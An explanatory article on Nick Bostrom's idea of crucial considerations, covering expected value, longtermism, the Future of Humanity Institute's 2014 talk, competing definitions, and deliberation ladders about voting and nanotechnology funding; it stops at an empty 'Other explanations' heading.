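# Crucial Considerations and the Founding of Macrostrategy as a Research Discipline

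## Background: judging actions by their long-run effects

A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that, once taken into account, overturns a conclusion about what to do, sometimes by showing that an apparently good project is harmful. Macrostrategy is the study of how present-day actions may connect to long-term outcomes for humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) built a research programme around these two ideas. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) explained crucial considerations to a conference of people interested in doing as much good as possible with limited money and time. He assumed that his listeners already judged actions by their expected effects, including effects millions of years away, though most people do not.

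### Expected value

People usually have to act before they know how things will turn out. A standard way to compare risky options is by their expected value: list the possible results of an action, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the products. In symbols, if the possible results have values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

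Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, illustrate expected value with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3. If it costs £2, a buyer who cares only about the average return should buy it, for an expected gain of £1. Now suppose the buyer reads the small print and finds that the prize is £100. The expected value falls to £1, and buying the ticket loses £1 on average. The new information changes the right decision even though the ticket itself is the same.

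Philosophers and economists call the general theory expected utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as an account of how people should choose, whether or not they do. Under this theory, whether a choice is right depends on what the chooser knows at the time, so a good bet can still lose. People can also discover later that a bet that looked good was a bad one.

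### Standards, subgoals and interventions

The lottery buyer can measure outcomes in pounds, but in larger decisions someone must first decide what to measure. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that judging how serious a risk is requires a standard of evaluation, such as one person's preferences or an ethical ranking of outcomes. In the 2014 talk, he holds such a standard fixed and distinguishes it from the plans people make to satisfy it.

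Suppose a government wants the lives of all people, present and future, to go as well as possible in total, and treats this as its ultimate standard of value. That aim is too general to act on directly, so the government adopts a more definite one, such as faster economic growth or a lower chance of human extinction. Bostrom calls this a high-level subgoal. An intervention is a particular action that serves a subgoal. For example, NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which has searched since 1996 for asteroids on course to hit the Earth, serves the subgoal of avoiding extinction. People in philanthropy often speak of a level between subgoals and interventions called a cause area, which is a field of work such as asteroid defence or global health. According to Bostrom, a cause area is worth choosing when it promises interventions with high leverage, meaning they do a lot of good for the effort.

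Mistakes at these levels have very different consequences. If the survey uses the wrong telescope, a better one can serve the same purpose. But if faster growth turned out to make the long-run future worse, every intervention that speeds up growth would do harm, and the most effective ones would do the most. Even a careful comparison of growth programmes would not reveal the problem, because they all share the subgoal of faster growth.

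### Why the far future weighs so heavily

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that people should bring about as much wellbeing as they can, counting everyone's equally. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson breaks the argument from utilitarianism to concern for the far future into three claims. The first is that a life lived millions of years from now is worth as much as an identical life today. The second is that one outcome is at least as good as another if the total value of the lives in it is at least as great. The third is that when outcomes are uncertain, we should compare the expected totals.

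The first claim looks odd to anyone used to economics, where a pound today is worth more than a pound in ten years. Greaves and colleagues reply that this holds for money because people expect to be richer later, and an extra pound does less for a rich person. They think pain is different. If one could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred, with no other consequences, they think one should clearly save the two.

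Suppose humanity has just a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century until then. Greaves and colleagues calculate that the expected number of future people is then at least 100 trillion (10¹⁴), more than 10,000 times the number alive today. The figure would be far larger if people settled other planets. By this standard, an action that slightly changes the prospects of all those people can therefore matter more than one that greatly helps everyone now living.

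Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that makes the same point without the calculations. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would end human history when it had hardly begun.

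How much this reasoning matters in practice depends on the numbers. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use mosquito nets as their benchmark for doing good in the near term. Nets cost about $4,000 per life saved, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then estimate the expected benefit of spending $100 on long-run projects, under three assumptions about how many beings will exist in the future.

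| Lives gained per $100, in expectation (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ future beings | 10¹⁴ future beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, spending up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km wide | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

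With the two larger futures, every row beats the nets. With the smallest, the pandemic row falls just short and the row for the remaining asteroids falls very far short. Of the opportunities still open, only the AI one clearly beats the nets in that case, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century and suppose that $1 billion would avert one such catastrophe in a hundred.

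The factual inputs can matter as much as the size of the future. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level asteroid strike this century. With 100 trillion future people, that comes to $400 per life. The second row of the table assumes the same number of future people but implies more than $3 million per life. The two works share two authors, appeared in the same year and use the same moral reasoning. Their figures differ because they are for different programmes and rest on different guesses about how likely a strike is, how likely it would be to kill everyone, and how much the money would help.

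A more basic doubt is whether anyone can steer the far future. Perhaps the effects of an action fade with time, so that its near-term effects dominate the calculation. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it is true of some decisions. For the others, they appeal to persistent states, which tend to last for a very long time once the world enters them. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows about a green. Most gusts make no lasting difference, but one that blows the ball into a hole does. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state. This reply defends the argument only for actions that change the odds of ending up in one persistent state rather than another. The distant effects of the great majority of actions remain hard to guess.

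The moral premises are also open to dispute. Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which making people's lives good matters but creating additional good lives has no value in itself. On that view, it is no great loss if trillions of possible people are never born. Others give more weight to bad lives than to good ones, or expect future lives to be bad overall, and might even welcome extinction. Greaves and colleagues respond that people with these views should still care about which lasting state humanity ends up in, for instance which values guide powerful AI systems. If so, the far future remains important, but changing a single moral premise can change what one should do about it.

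Bostrom argues that if a charity saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on humanity's chances of long-term survival would almost certainly outweigh the direct benefit, and that this indirect effect could be positive or negative. Someone who accepts this argument has a strong reason to care about the far future but, so far, no assurance that familiar good deeds improve it.

### Existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

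Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second half of the definition covers outcomes other than extinction, so a world regime that permanently blocked all further technological progress would count even if nobody died. A war that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually recovered. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%, and warned that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement.

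Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) contrast it with ordinary appeals to think long-term about poverty or climate change, which usually look decades or perhaps a century ahead. Longtermists take seriously effects thousands or millions of years away. Strong longtermism, which Greaves and MacAskill defend, holds that far-future effects are the most important feature of what people do today. The word "longtermism" was coined after the 2014 talk, but Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that humanity's distant prospects were of overriding importance.

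Effective altruism is both a movement and a research area. In *Effective altruism*, MacAskill and Pummer define it as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and then trying to do it without violating any side-constraints (moral limits on the means one may use). An effective altruist therefore need not be a utilitarian or a longtermist. But anyone trying to do the most good will eventually have to decide how much the far future counts, which can affect whether they fund mosquito nets or asteroid surveys.

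### Bostrom, FHI and the talk of 9 July 2014

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from what is now the Oxford Martin School, and brought together philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to study large questions about humanity's future. The university closed it on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute lists existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism among the ideas it helped start. Bostrom's best-known book from those years, *Superintelligence*, on the prospect of machines far more intelligent than humans, came out in the same year as the talk.

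The occasion was Good Done Right, a three-day conference on effective altruism at All Souls College, Oxford, from 7 to 9 July 2014. Pablo Stafforini, in *Good Done Right*, says it was perhaps the first conference of its kind. The movement was then small and rather academic. The Uehiro Centre's *Call for Registration* described it as "a growing intellectual movement" and put existential risk last in a list of topics that began with people's obligations in an unequal world and the cost-effectiveness of aid. Several speakers discussed how to choose among ways of pursuing a goal they took as given. The economist Rachel Glennerster spoke about methods of cost-effectiveness analysis, and Jeremy Lauer about how the World Health Organization sets health priorities. Parfit spoke about a puzzle concerning the value of very large populations.

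Bostrom spoke on the last day. Nick Beckstead, another Oxford philosopher, had talked before lunch about how a long-run perspective could help people choose causes, and Bostrom said he would build on that. He wanted his audience to ask, before choosing causes, whether the world is better with more or less of the things they were trying to promote.

Stafforini transcribed the talk because he found it so valuable, and his transcript is the published text. An audio recording and Bostrom's slides also survive. Bostrom told the audience that the material was "very much a work in progress" and that some of it would be muddled, and he presented many of his practical conclusions as guesses. One of his descriptions of a crucial consideration uses "possibly" in the transcript but "plausibly", a somewhat higher bar, on his slide. The idea predated the talk, which is best read as a progress report from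 a group that had been using the concept for some time. In the fuller version of the transcript on Stafforini's own site, Bostrom introduces two of his three descriptions as earlier attempts.

Several questions remained open. What separates a crucial consideration from an argument that is merely important? If new crucial considerations keep reversing earlier ones, when is it reasonable to stop searching and act? Could a simpler target, such as lowering the risk of existential catastrophe, replace a calculation of long-run effects that nobody can complete? Bostrom also thought the search for missing considerations deserved serious investment. Does that search need its own research field, and what would the field do that forecasters and policy analysts do not? FHI spent another decade on this work and other organisations have since taken it up, so another question is whether it has improved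 anyone's decisions.

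## What a crucial consideration is

Bostrom began the talk with the example of a hiker in a forest who has a map, a compass and a load of water. The hiker makes sensible refinements, such as taking a more exact bearing or working out how much water to pour away without running out. Then the hiker looks at the compass more closely and finds that the magnet has come loose. The needle could have turned by any amount, so its position is unrelated to north, and the effort spent reading it precisely was wasted.

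Bostrom calls the bearing and the water normal considerations and the loose magnet a crucial one. The loose magnet takes away the hiker's reason for thinking the current direction is right, but gives no reason to go another way. The destination might still lie straight ahead. The hiker therefore gains nothing by turning round, whereas someone who learns that a plan does harm would naturally stop or do the opposite.

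### Three definitions and their history

Bostrom defined a crucial consideration in three ways. First, it is a consideration that, if taken into account, would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. Second, it is an idea or argument that might reveal the need for "a major change of direction or priority." Third, for utilitarians, it is one that "radically changes the expected value" of a high-level subgoal.

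These definitions cover slightly different things. The overturning definition requires that a consideration would change a conclusion about what to do, while the change-of-direction definition requires only that it might, so an argument can qualify while people are still checking it. The expected-value definition concerns only the expected value of one subgoal, which can change a lot without altering anyone's plans.

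The term is at least seven years older than the talk. In *Technological revolutions*, a chapter in a book on nanotechnology, Bostrom (2007) discussed why it is hard to judge the ethics of a technological revolution before it has properly begun. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, and it may change culture and perhaps human nature as well as material life. *Crucial consideration*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, traces the concept to page 149 of that chapter. An earlier version credited the 2014 talk, but its editors later corrected the date.

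In the passage the entry quotes, Bostrom worries that some crucial consideration "lurks" around the corner. Anyone who thought of it and gave it its due weight would see that their struggles so far had been "orthogonal or worse" to the right direction, meaning that they had made no progress toward the goal or had moved away from it. The 2007 wording therefore already covered both the loose magnet and the plan that does harm.

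Bostrom uses the term again in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, where he recommends the search for crucial considerations as one form of strategic analysis. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to that chapter, summarises his definition as an idea that could change our views substantially, for instance by reversing whether important interventions seem desirable. This is close to the change-of-direction definition, which is similarly tentative ("might"). The expected-value definition is more precise than either. In 2007 the concept served mainly to warn people that they might have missed something. Once Bostrom tied it to expected value, people could ask, at least in principle, how large a given consideration was.

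### Why the expected-value definition needs a fixed standard

The drawback of the added precision is that an expected-value calculation needs a standard for assigning values. Bostrom therefore holds that standard fixed while people revise their views about which subgoals serve it.

Suppose a utilitarian donor believes that 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a programme would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The donor values the programme at one trillion lives. An argument then convinces the donor of the person-affecting view, on which only the eight billion people already alive count, so the donor now values the programme at 80 million lives. The donor is using a different standard, but the facts about the programme are the same, so its expected value has not changed under either standard.

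The donor may still move the money elsewhere. An argument about the standard itself can therefore overturn a conclusion about what to do without meeting the expected-value definition. Bostrom says that outside a utilitarian context one might "retreat" to the informal definitions, because utilitarianism is one of the things people could come to question. Giving each moral theory a probability and averaging across them might repair the expected-value definition, but that requires an exchange rate between the theories' units of value, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

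Some of Bostrom's own candidates fit only the looser wording. A slide in his deck lists areas that may still contain crucial considerations, including the choice between total, average and negative forms of aggregative ethics. Choosing between these means choosing a standard, namely whether to increase the sum of wellbeing, increase its average, or concentrate on reducing suffering. Another entry is "infinite paralysis". If the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy lives, adding a few more happy ones does not change the totals in any ordinary arithmetic. The utilitarian still holds the same standard but can no longer use it to compare actions.

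### Sign, ranking and size

With the standard fixed, a new finding about a project can change whether the project is good or bad on balance, where it ranks among the options, or only how much is at stake. People often confuse these effects.

The sign of something is whether we want more or less of it, regardless of how much it matters or how easily anyone could affect it. Bostrom gives the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues no longer have to enter every address by hand. The list costs almost nothing and saves everyone time, but its main effect on the wider world might be to speed up AI research by a tiny amount. If faster AI progress is bad in expectation, as Bostrom guessed, the mailing list may be too, in which case its sign is negative even though its effect is tiny.

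*Nick Bostrom an introduction draft* (2021), a beginner's guide to Bostrom's work, describes a larger case. To prepare for future pandemics, a scientist does gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. After learning more about the history of laboratory leaks, the scientist comes to think that the research makes a severe pandemic more likely.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the scientist first values the project at +10, in whatever units the standard supplies. After reading about the leaks, the scientist sees a 30% chance that the project is really worth −50 and a 70% chance that the original estimate was right. The expected value is now

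0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = 7 − 15 = −8.

The scientist should stop the project despite still thinking, by odds of more than two to one, that it will do good. If p is the probability that the project is worth −50 rather than 10, its expected value is 10(1 − p) − 50p. This is negative whenever p is above one in six, or about 17%, so an argument can be crucial even for someone who thinks it is probably wrong.

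Now suppose the scientist could instead run a rival project worth +8, or do nothing, which is worth 0. The table compares four possible findings about the original project.

| New expected value of the original project (previously +10) | Its sign | Best option | Is the old conclusion overturned? | Is the change in expected value radical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | Positive | Original project | No | No |
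| +1,000 | Positive | Original project | No | Yes |
| +7 | Positive | Rival project | Yes | No |
| −8 | Negative | Rival project | Yes | Yes |

Under all of the definitions, the move to +12 is a normal consideration and the fall to −8 is a crucial one. The definitions differ on the two middle rows. A jump to +1,000 meets the expected-value definition but doesn't change what the scientist does. A drop to +7 overturns the scientist's conclusion, but the change is hardly radical.

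One way to measure how much each finding matters is by what the scientist would lose by never learning of it. If she misses the drop to +7, she runs a project worth 7 when one worth 8 was available, and loses 1. If she misses the fall to −8, she loses 16. By this measure, a reversal of sign is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding to matter. If a project's value falls from +0.1 to −0.1, its sign reverses, but continuing the project does almost no harm.

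A change in size can still redirect effort in two ways. First, the scientist who learns that the project is worth +1,000 might hire more staff or give up other things to work on it. Second, the change may apply to some options and not others. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures, raising the number of future beings from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ makes every long-run project 10,000 times as valuable, so the order of those projects stays the same. But the benefit of mosquito nets stays fixed in the comparison, so spending on pandemics goes from slightly worse than the nets to thousands of times better.

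### Components

In his slides, Bostrom defines a crucial consideration component as an argument, idea or piece of data that is not crucial on its own but has "a substantial probability of serving a central role" within a crucial consideration. In the talk, he said people typically find such a component intriguing but don't know what to make of it. Another component might later make it relevant to a decision.

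Bostrom's example of insects shows how two ideas can combine, although he did not divide it this way himself. There are an enormous number of insects, but for someone who cares only about wellbeing, this doesn't matter if insects feel nothing. Insects may also be sentient, which would matter little if there were only a few of them. Together, these ideas suggest that a policy's effects on insects might outweigh its effects on people and farm animals. Bostrom claimed only that the question is open and could matter a great deal.

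Someone who calculates expected values does not have to wait for the missing piece. A person who knows how many insects there are, and gives even a small probability to their being sentient, should already count them to some degree. In the laboratory example, a first report might raise the probability of harm from zero to 12%, which lowers the project's expected value from +10 to +2.8. The scientist continues if no rival project is available. A second report raises the probability to 30%, which lowers the expected value to −8, and the scientist stops. The first report did not change the decision, but it accounted for 7.2 of the total fall of 18. The label "component" is most useful where people cannot do even this rough calculation because they do not know what the missing piece would be.

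That also makes components hard to identify, because nobody can say how likely an idea is to play a central role in an argument that nobody has thought of. In practice, an idea counts as a component if an experienced researcher finds it intriguing. The EA Forum entry requires only that a component have "the potential" to become crucial when joined to other considerations. Almost any fact has that potential, so Bostrom's requirement of a substantial probability is worth keeping, even if people can only estimate that probability roughly.

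### Related ideas

Value of information is decision theorists' measure of how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if the chooser learns something before making it. Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* presents the search for crucial considerations as a way of maximizing the value of information. The two concepts differ, however, because value of information is a property of an inquiry, estimated before the result is known, while a crucial consideration is something an inquiry might find. A thorough safety review of the laboratory could have been well worth commissioning even if it found nothing wrong, and the scientist might hear the decisive fact by chance over lunch. Calculating the value of information also requires a list of possible results, and that list leaves out the most troubling crucial considerations because nobody has thought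 of them.

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, a defeater is a reason that removes the justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, as the record of laboratory leaks is for the scientist's belief that the research does good. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief, as the loose magnet is for the hiker's belief about where north lies. Crucial considerations often defeat a belief, but most defeaters have little practical importance, such as a notice that the café has changed its opening hours. Some crucial considerations defeat no belief, because they raise a question on which people had no view. For example, many donors have never formed an opinion about insects.

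A crux is a claim in a disagreement such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the matter in dispute. Suppose two colleagues accept all the numbers in the laboratory example except the probability of harm, which one puts at 10% and the other at 30%. One estimate is below the one-in-six threshold and the other is above it, so the first colleague favours the project and the second opposes it. The probability of harm is their crux. A crux exists only where people disagree, and they can usually find it by questioning each other. But two people who agree completely may both have missed the same crucial consideration, and comparing their reasons will not reveal it.

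An unknown unknown is something people do not know and do not realise they do not know. A slide at the end of Bostrom's deck lists hazardous future technologies, from machine intelligence to geoengineering, and gives the last four entries as "Unknown". A crucial consideration may start as an unknown unknown, but it stops being one as soon as somebody states it, and it can remain crucial for years while people argue about whether it is right. Most unknown unknowns would not change anyone's plans if they were discovered.

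### Is it relative to what someone already believes?

The overturning definition refers to the conclusions people would "otherwise reach", so whether something is crucial depends on what they have already taken into account. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 29* inferred that a crucial consideration must contradict answers we already feel certain about, and that we should therefore seek other opinions where we are most confident. This goes a little too far, since people can also discover a priority on which they had no firm opinion.

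The overturning definition has the odd consequence that whether a flaw is crucial can depend on the order of discovery. Suppose the scientist's project has two separate flaws, each of which lowers its expected value by 18. The first flaw found is crucial because it lowers the value from +10 to −8, so the scientist stops. The second lowers it from −8 to −26, which doesn't change what the scientist does, so it isn't crucial. If the second finding instead raised the value by 18, the project would be back at +10 and the scientist would be on what Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder, a sequence of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that point in opposite directions.

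The expected-value definition depends less on anyone's plans. A person who has never thought of promoting economic growth can still recognise an argument that growth is harmful as a crucial consideration about growth. The definition still depends on prior beliefs, because expected values do. A consideration may be new to one donor but familiar to every specialist. When Bostrom speaks of finding missing crucial considerations, he means ones missing from the thinking of a whole community, which is a much higher standard.

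### Can a false argument count?

The same reader asked how anyone could look for ideas that contradict their firmest views without having to consider crackpot theories. Taken literally, the overturning definition includes crackpot theories whenever they change someone's conclusion. For example, a clever speaker could change the scientist's conclusion by using bad arithmetic to argue that the laboratory is dangerous.

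The better test, from the 2007 passage, is what would happen if we gave a consideration its "due weight". A consideration that rests on bad arithmetic deserves no weight, so it fails this test. The EA Forum entry's definition similarly requires that a crucial consideration "warrants" a major reassessment, whether or not it causes one.

An argument can deserve weight and still be false. Suppose the scientist relied on an official report of past leaks that later turns out to be a forgery. Stopping the project was the right choice on the evidence, because there was good reason to believe the report at the time. The report was false but still changed the expected value, and the discovery of the forgery is also crucial. The change-of-direction definition fits this case less well, because a report cannot "reveal" a need that does not exist. It seems best to say that a false argument can be a crucial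 consideration if it deserves serious weight on the available evidence. But someone captivated by a new argument cannot easily tell whether it deserves the weight they are giving it.

### Is the definition too broad?

Bostrom sets no threshold for what counts as "radical" or "major". The expected-value definition stays narrow because it requires the change to concern a high-level subgoal, but later definitions tend to drop this requirement. The EA Forum entry refers to a major reassessment of "a cause or intervention", and Effective Altruism Concepts refers to a likely major shift in our view of interventions or areas. *Crucial Considerations*, last updated in 2017 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, covers ideas that "potentially imply radical changes to our world-view and priorities".

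Under the EA Forum's definition, a trial showing that a medicine does not work would be a crucial consideration for a charity that distributes it. Under Bostrom's expected-value definition it would not be, because the subgoal of improving health is as valuable as before and the charity only needs a different medicine. The gain-of-function example is a borderline case. The record of laboratory leaks counts against one method of preventing pandemics without making prevention less desirable, but abandoning that method would be a major change of direction for a scientist who has built a career on it.

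Bostrom himself is not strict about this, if the summary of *Superintelligence* is accurate, since it also mentions interventions. A user on the EA Forum proposed applying the site's "crucial consideration" tag only to posts about the concept, not to posts about particular candidates. The definition is so broad that the tag could otherwise apply to any post that argues for a large change of mind.

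A vague boundary does little harm to someone deciding where to look for mistakes, because dramatic cases such as the fall from +10 to −8 are clear enough. It matters more to anyone counting how many crucial considerations researchers have found, or measuring how often new ones appear. The failed medicine would count under one definition and not under another. Since there are far more failed medicines than arguments that economic growth is harmful, the choice of definition could greatly change the total.

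## Deliberation ladders: when the verdict keeps reversing

The scientist whose second finding cancels the first is on a short deliberation ladder. Bostrom thinks people who ask what is best for the long-run future often meet such reversals, sometimes many times on the same question. He gave two examples of longer ladders, one about voting and one about nanotechnology, and warned that both were only illustrations.

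### The voting ladder

A slide by Bostrom lists ten steps in a citizen's reasoning about whether to vote in a national election, followed by a blank eleventh. The citizen first decides to vote for the better candidate. But one vote almost never decides an election, so the time is better spent elsewhere (don't vote). Then again, the result affects millions of lives, so even a one-in-several-million chance of deciding it is worth the trip (vote). If the election is close enough for one vote to matter, voters are split about evenly, so either the candidates are equally good or voters are bad at telling which is better (don't vote). The citizen is a better judge than most (vote), but nearly everyone believes that about themselves (don't vote). Someone who has reasoned this far must be unusually astute (vote), and an unusually astute person has better things to do (don't vote). Friends may think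 an abstainer disloyal (vote), or they may be impressed by the explanation (don't vote).

Some invented numbers put much of this into one sum. Suppose a vote has a one-in-five-million chance of deciding the election, and the better candidate would be worth £100 to each of 60 million people, or £6 billion in all. If q is the probability that the citizen picks the better candidate, the expected benefit of voting is

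(1/5,000,000) × £6 billion × (2q − 1) = £1,200 × (2q − 1).

The formula includes the factor 2q − 1 because a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good. The benefit is £240 for a citizen who is right 60% of the time and zero for one who does no better than chance. The steps about close elections, better judgement, overconfidence and astuteness are mostly arguments about q. A citizen who works through them revises one estimate four times, and the verdict reverses because each revision ends in a yes or a no. If voting takes an hour that the citizen values at £20, it is worthwhile whenever q is above about 51%.

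### The nanotechnology ladder

Nanotechnology here means the molecular machines that the engineer Eric Drexler called replicating assemblers in *Engines of Creation*. These machines could make almost anything, including more of themselves, from common materials. The word now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science, as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2015) noted. Bostrom said this line of reasoning first came up over nanotechnology, but that the same reasoning could apply to other technologies with large benefits and dangers.

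The considerations and verdicts in the table are Bostrom's. The last column adds how each consideration bears on the one above it.

| Consideration | Verdict | Effect on the previous consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it | – |
| It could also lead to weapons that threaten human survival | Don't fund it | Outweighs it |
| Someone will develop it anyway, and if responsible people refrain, irresponsible people will do it | Fund it | Changes the question |
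| Responsible developers already lead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare | Don't add funding | Changes the question |
| Serious preparation starts only when a massive project does, and a project that starts earlier takes longer | Launch a project now | Refutes it |
| Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance could reduce the danger if it came first | Oppose extra funding | Outweighs it |
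| Opposing the funding would antagonize scientists | Don't oppose extra funding | Changes the question |

According to the argument about weapons, all the benefits still hold, but a larger harm outweighs them. Drexler feared that artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

The reply about irresponsible developers comes from chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler considers ways of stopping nanotechnology and rejects them all. Researchers who hold back leave the work to others. A ban in one country or alliance lets another, perhaps more repressive, power take the lead. A worldwide ban would require inspectors to find microscopic machines, and no clear line separates nanotechnology from ordinary biochemistry. Nanotechnology is still as dangerous, but refusing to fund it would not keep the world free of it, so what matters is who develops it first.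 The reply depends on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that technology could possibly provide. If a ban could hold for centuries, the argument about weapons would stand.

In the same chapter, Drexler observes that the democracies already lead in software and biotechnology, and he wants them to keep a lead large enough to let them proceed with caution. In Bostrom's ladder, a similar premise is a reason against extra spending, since a secure leader has no need to hurry. The warning about irresponsible developers was a reason not to give up, so a government could accept both arguments by keeping its research programme at its present size.

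Only the argument about preparation directly refutes the one before it. Suppose a project launched today would take 30 years, while one launched in ten years would take 22 because it would start from better technology. Launching today brings the machines two years sooner, in year 30 instead of year 32. If people prepare steadily from now on, launching today gives them two fewer years to prepare. But if they prepare only while a project is under way, launching today gives them eight more years, 30 instead of 22.

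However, this argument supports starting the project early, not finishing it quickly. If extra money shortened the project launched today to 20 years, people would have less time to prepare than if they had waited. In the talk, Bostrom recommended pushing hard to launch the project immediately, but he wrote on his slide that "we should push on as hard as we can", which goes further than the argument allows.

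Bostrom credits Drexler with the point about preparation, but it does not appear in chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler recommends "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until people are ready for them. Drexler comes closer in chapter 11, where he argues that effective defences would themselves require assemblers, so people could not build them until dangerous replicators were already possible. The claim that nobody prepares before a massive project begins is also a little too strong. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that a few small non-profits have worked on the technology and on policy for it.

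According to the argument about superintelligence, an early launch does give people more time to prepare, but if superintelligence and nanotechnology are both coming anyway, the benefit of facing superintelligence first is larger. A superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Drexler suggests something related in his eleventh chapter, that automated engineers working a million times faster than humans could make a million years' progress on defences in one year.

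Drexler also warned that attempts at suppression would "alienate concerned researchers" and set potential allies against each other. This is a reason for a small group not to campaign for slower progress, but someone who accepts it can still think slower progress would be safer. Bostrom seems to have been in that position, since later in the talk he still listed nanotechnology among the things he wanted to go more slowly.

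So three of the six changes of verdict involve a change of question. But a funder who must approve or reject a particular grant still gets advice that runs yes, no, yes, no, yes, no. The last step does not restore the yes, because a funder can decline to oppose a grant without making it. People facing real choices about nanotechnology have been similarly unsure. Coefficient Giving describes itself as "highly uncertain" about how to weigh the risks and benefits of speeding up nanotechnology. In *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, a potential contributor to a free design program that Drexler launched worries about hastening nanotechnology before the world is ready, and ends up confused and leaning towards not helping.

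### Why utilitarians might meet more ladders

Bostrom compares the utilitarian with someone who wants a healthy family, a successful career and some relaxation. Billions of people have pursued those ordinary aims and seen the results, so people already know the basics of how to achieve them. Evolution may also have shaped people to want things they can get. Most of what a utilitarian cares about, however, lies in places and times that nobody has experienced.

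The history of technology supports this explanation. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), Bostrom suggests asking how well people could have assessed earlier revolutions in advance. Farming greatly increased the population but worsened nutrition, at least at first. Printing helped bring about the scientific revolution, and a few centuries later improved presses mass-produced *Mein Kampf*. But the voting ladder shows that familiarity is not enough. People have held countless elections, yet voters never find out how the country would have fared under the other candidate, so they get no feedback on the choice itself. If this lack of feedback causes ladders, we should expect anyone making large, one-off decisions to meet them, whether or not they are utilitarians.

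Bostrom's remarks about scale better explain why utilitarians would be especially prone to these reversals. An ordinary person probably does not value raising a thousand children a thousand times as much as raising one, but a utilitarian values a thousand equally good lives a thousand times as much as one. Suppose a project saves 1,000 people now, and 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. An argument that the project raises the risk of extinction by one in a billion subtracts 100,000 expected lives and reverses the verdict. Another argument, that it also lowers the risk by two in a billion, adds 200,000 and reverses it again. Someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive would subtract 8 lives, then add 16, and favour the project throughout. Nobody can estimate risks to within one in a billion, so the utilitarian's verdict can depend on effects far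 too small to measure.

The same would be true of anyone whose goals grow without limit. Bostrom's slide has "some versions of egoism" alongside utilitarianism as hard to grasp, and an egoist who wanted to live for as many billions of years as possible would have to make similar calculations.

Bostrom also blames difficulties in understanding the utilitarian goal, such as how to apply it if the universe might be infinite. This explains some crucial considerations but fits ladders less well, because a person who cannot compare infinite totals reaches no verdict rather than one that keeps reversing. Neither of his two examples includes a dispute about what the goal means.

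Bostrom also suggests that humanity may be fairly close to a turning point in history, such as the arrival of superintelligence. People can make out some of what will shape the future but cannot yet tell what to do about it. This would explain why the nanotechnology ladder is so concerned with timing. It also suggests that verdicts should settle as the turning point gets nearer, but Bostrom's own views on AI may not fit this pattern. In 2014 he wanted AI to arrive somewhat more slowly than it was likely to. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a new working paper of his as a case for "cautious acceleration" and a striking evolution in his thinking. But the paper's title limits it to considerations "for existing people", a narrower standard than the one in the talk, so the two verdicts need not conflict.

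Finally, Bostrom suggests that people have recently found powerful new concepts for thinking about these questions and have not yet exhausted them. If so, reversals should become rarer as people exhaust those concepts. The nanotechnology ladder is weak evidence for this explanation, because Drexler published the points about irresponsible developers, the existing lead and alienated researchers in 1986, almost three decades before the talk.

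### Other explanations

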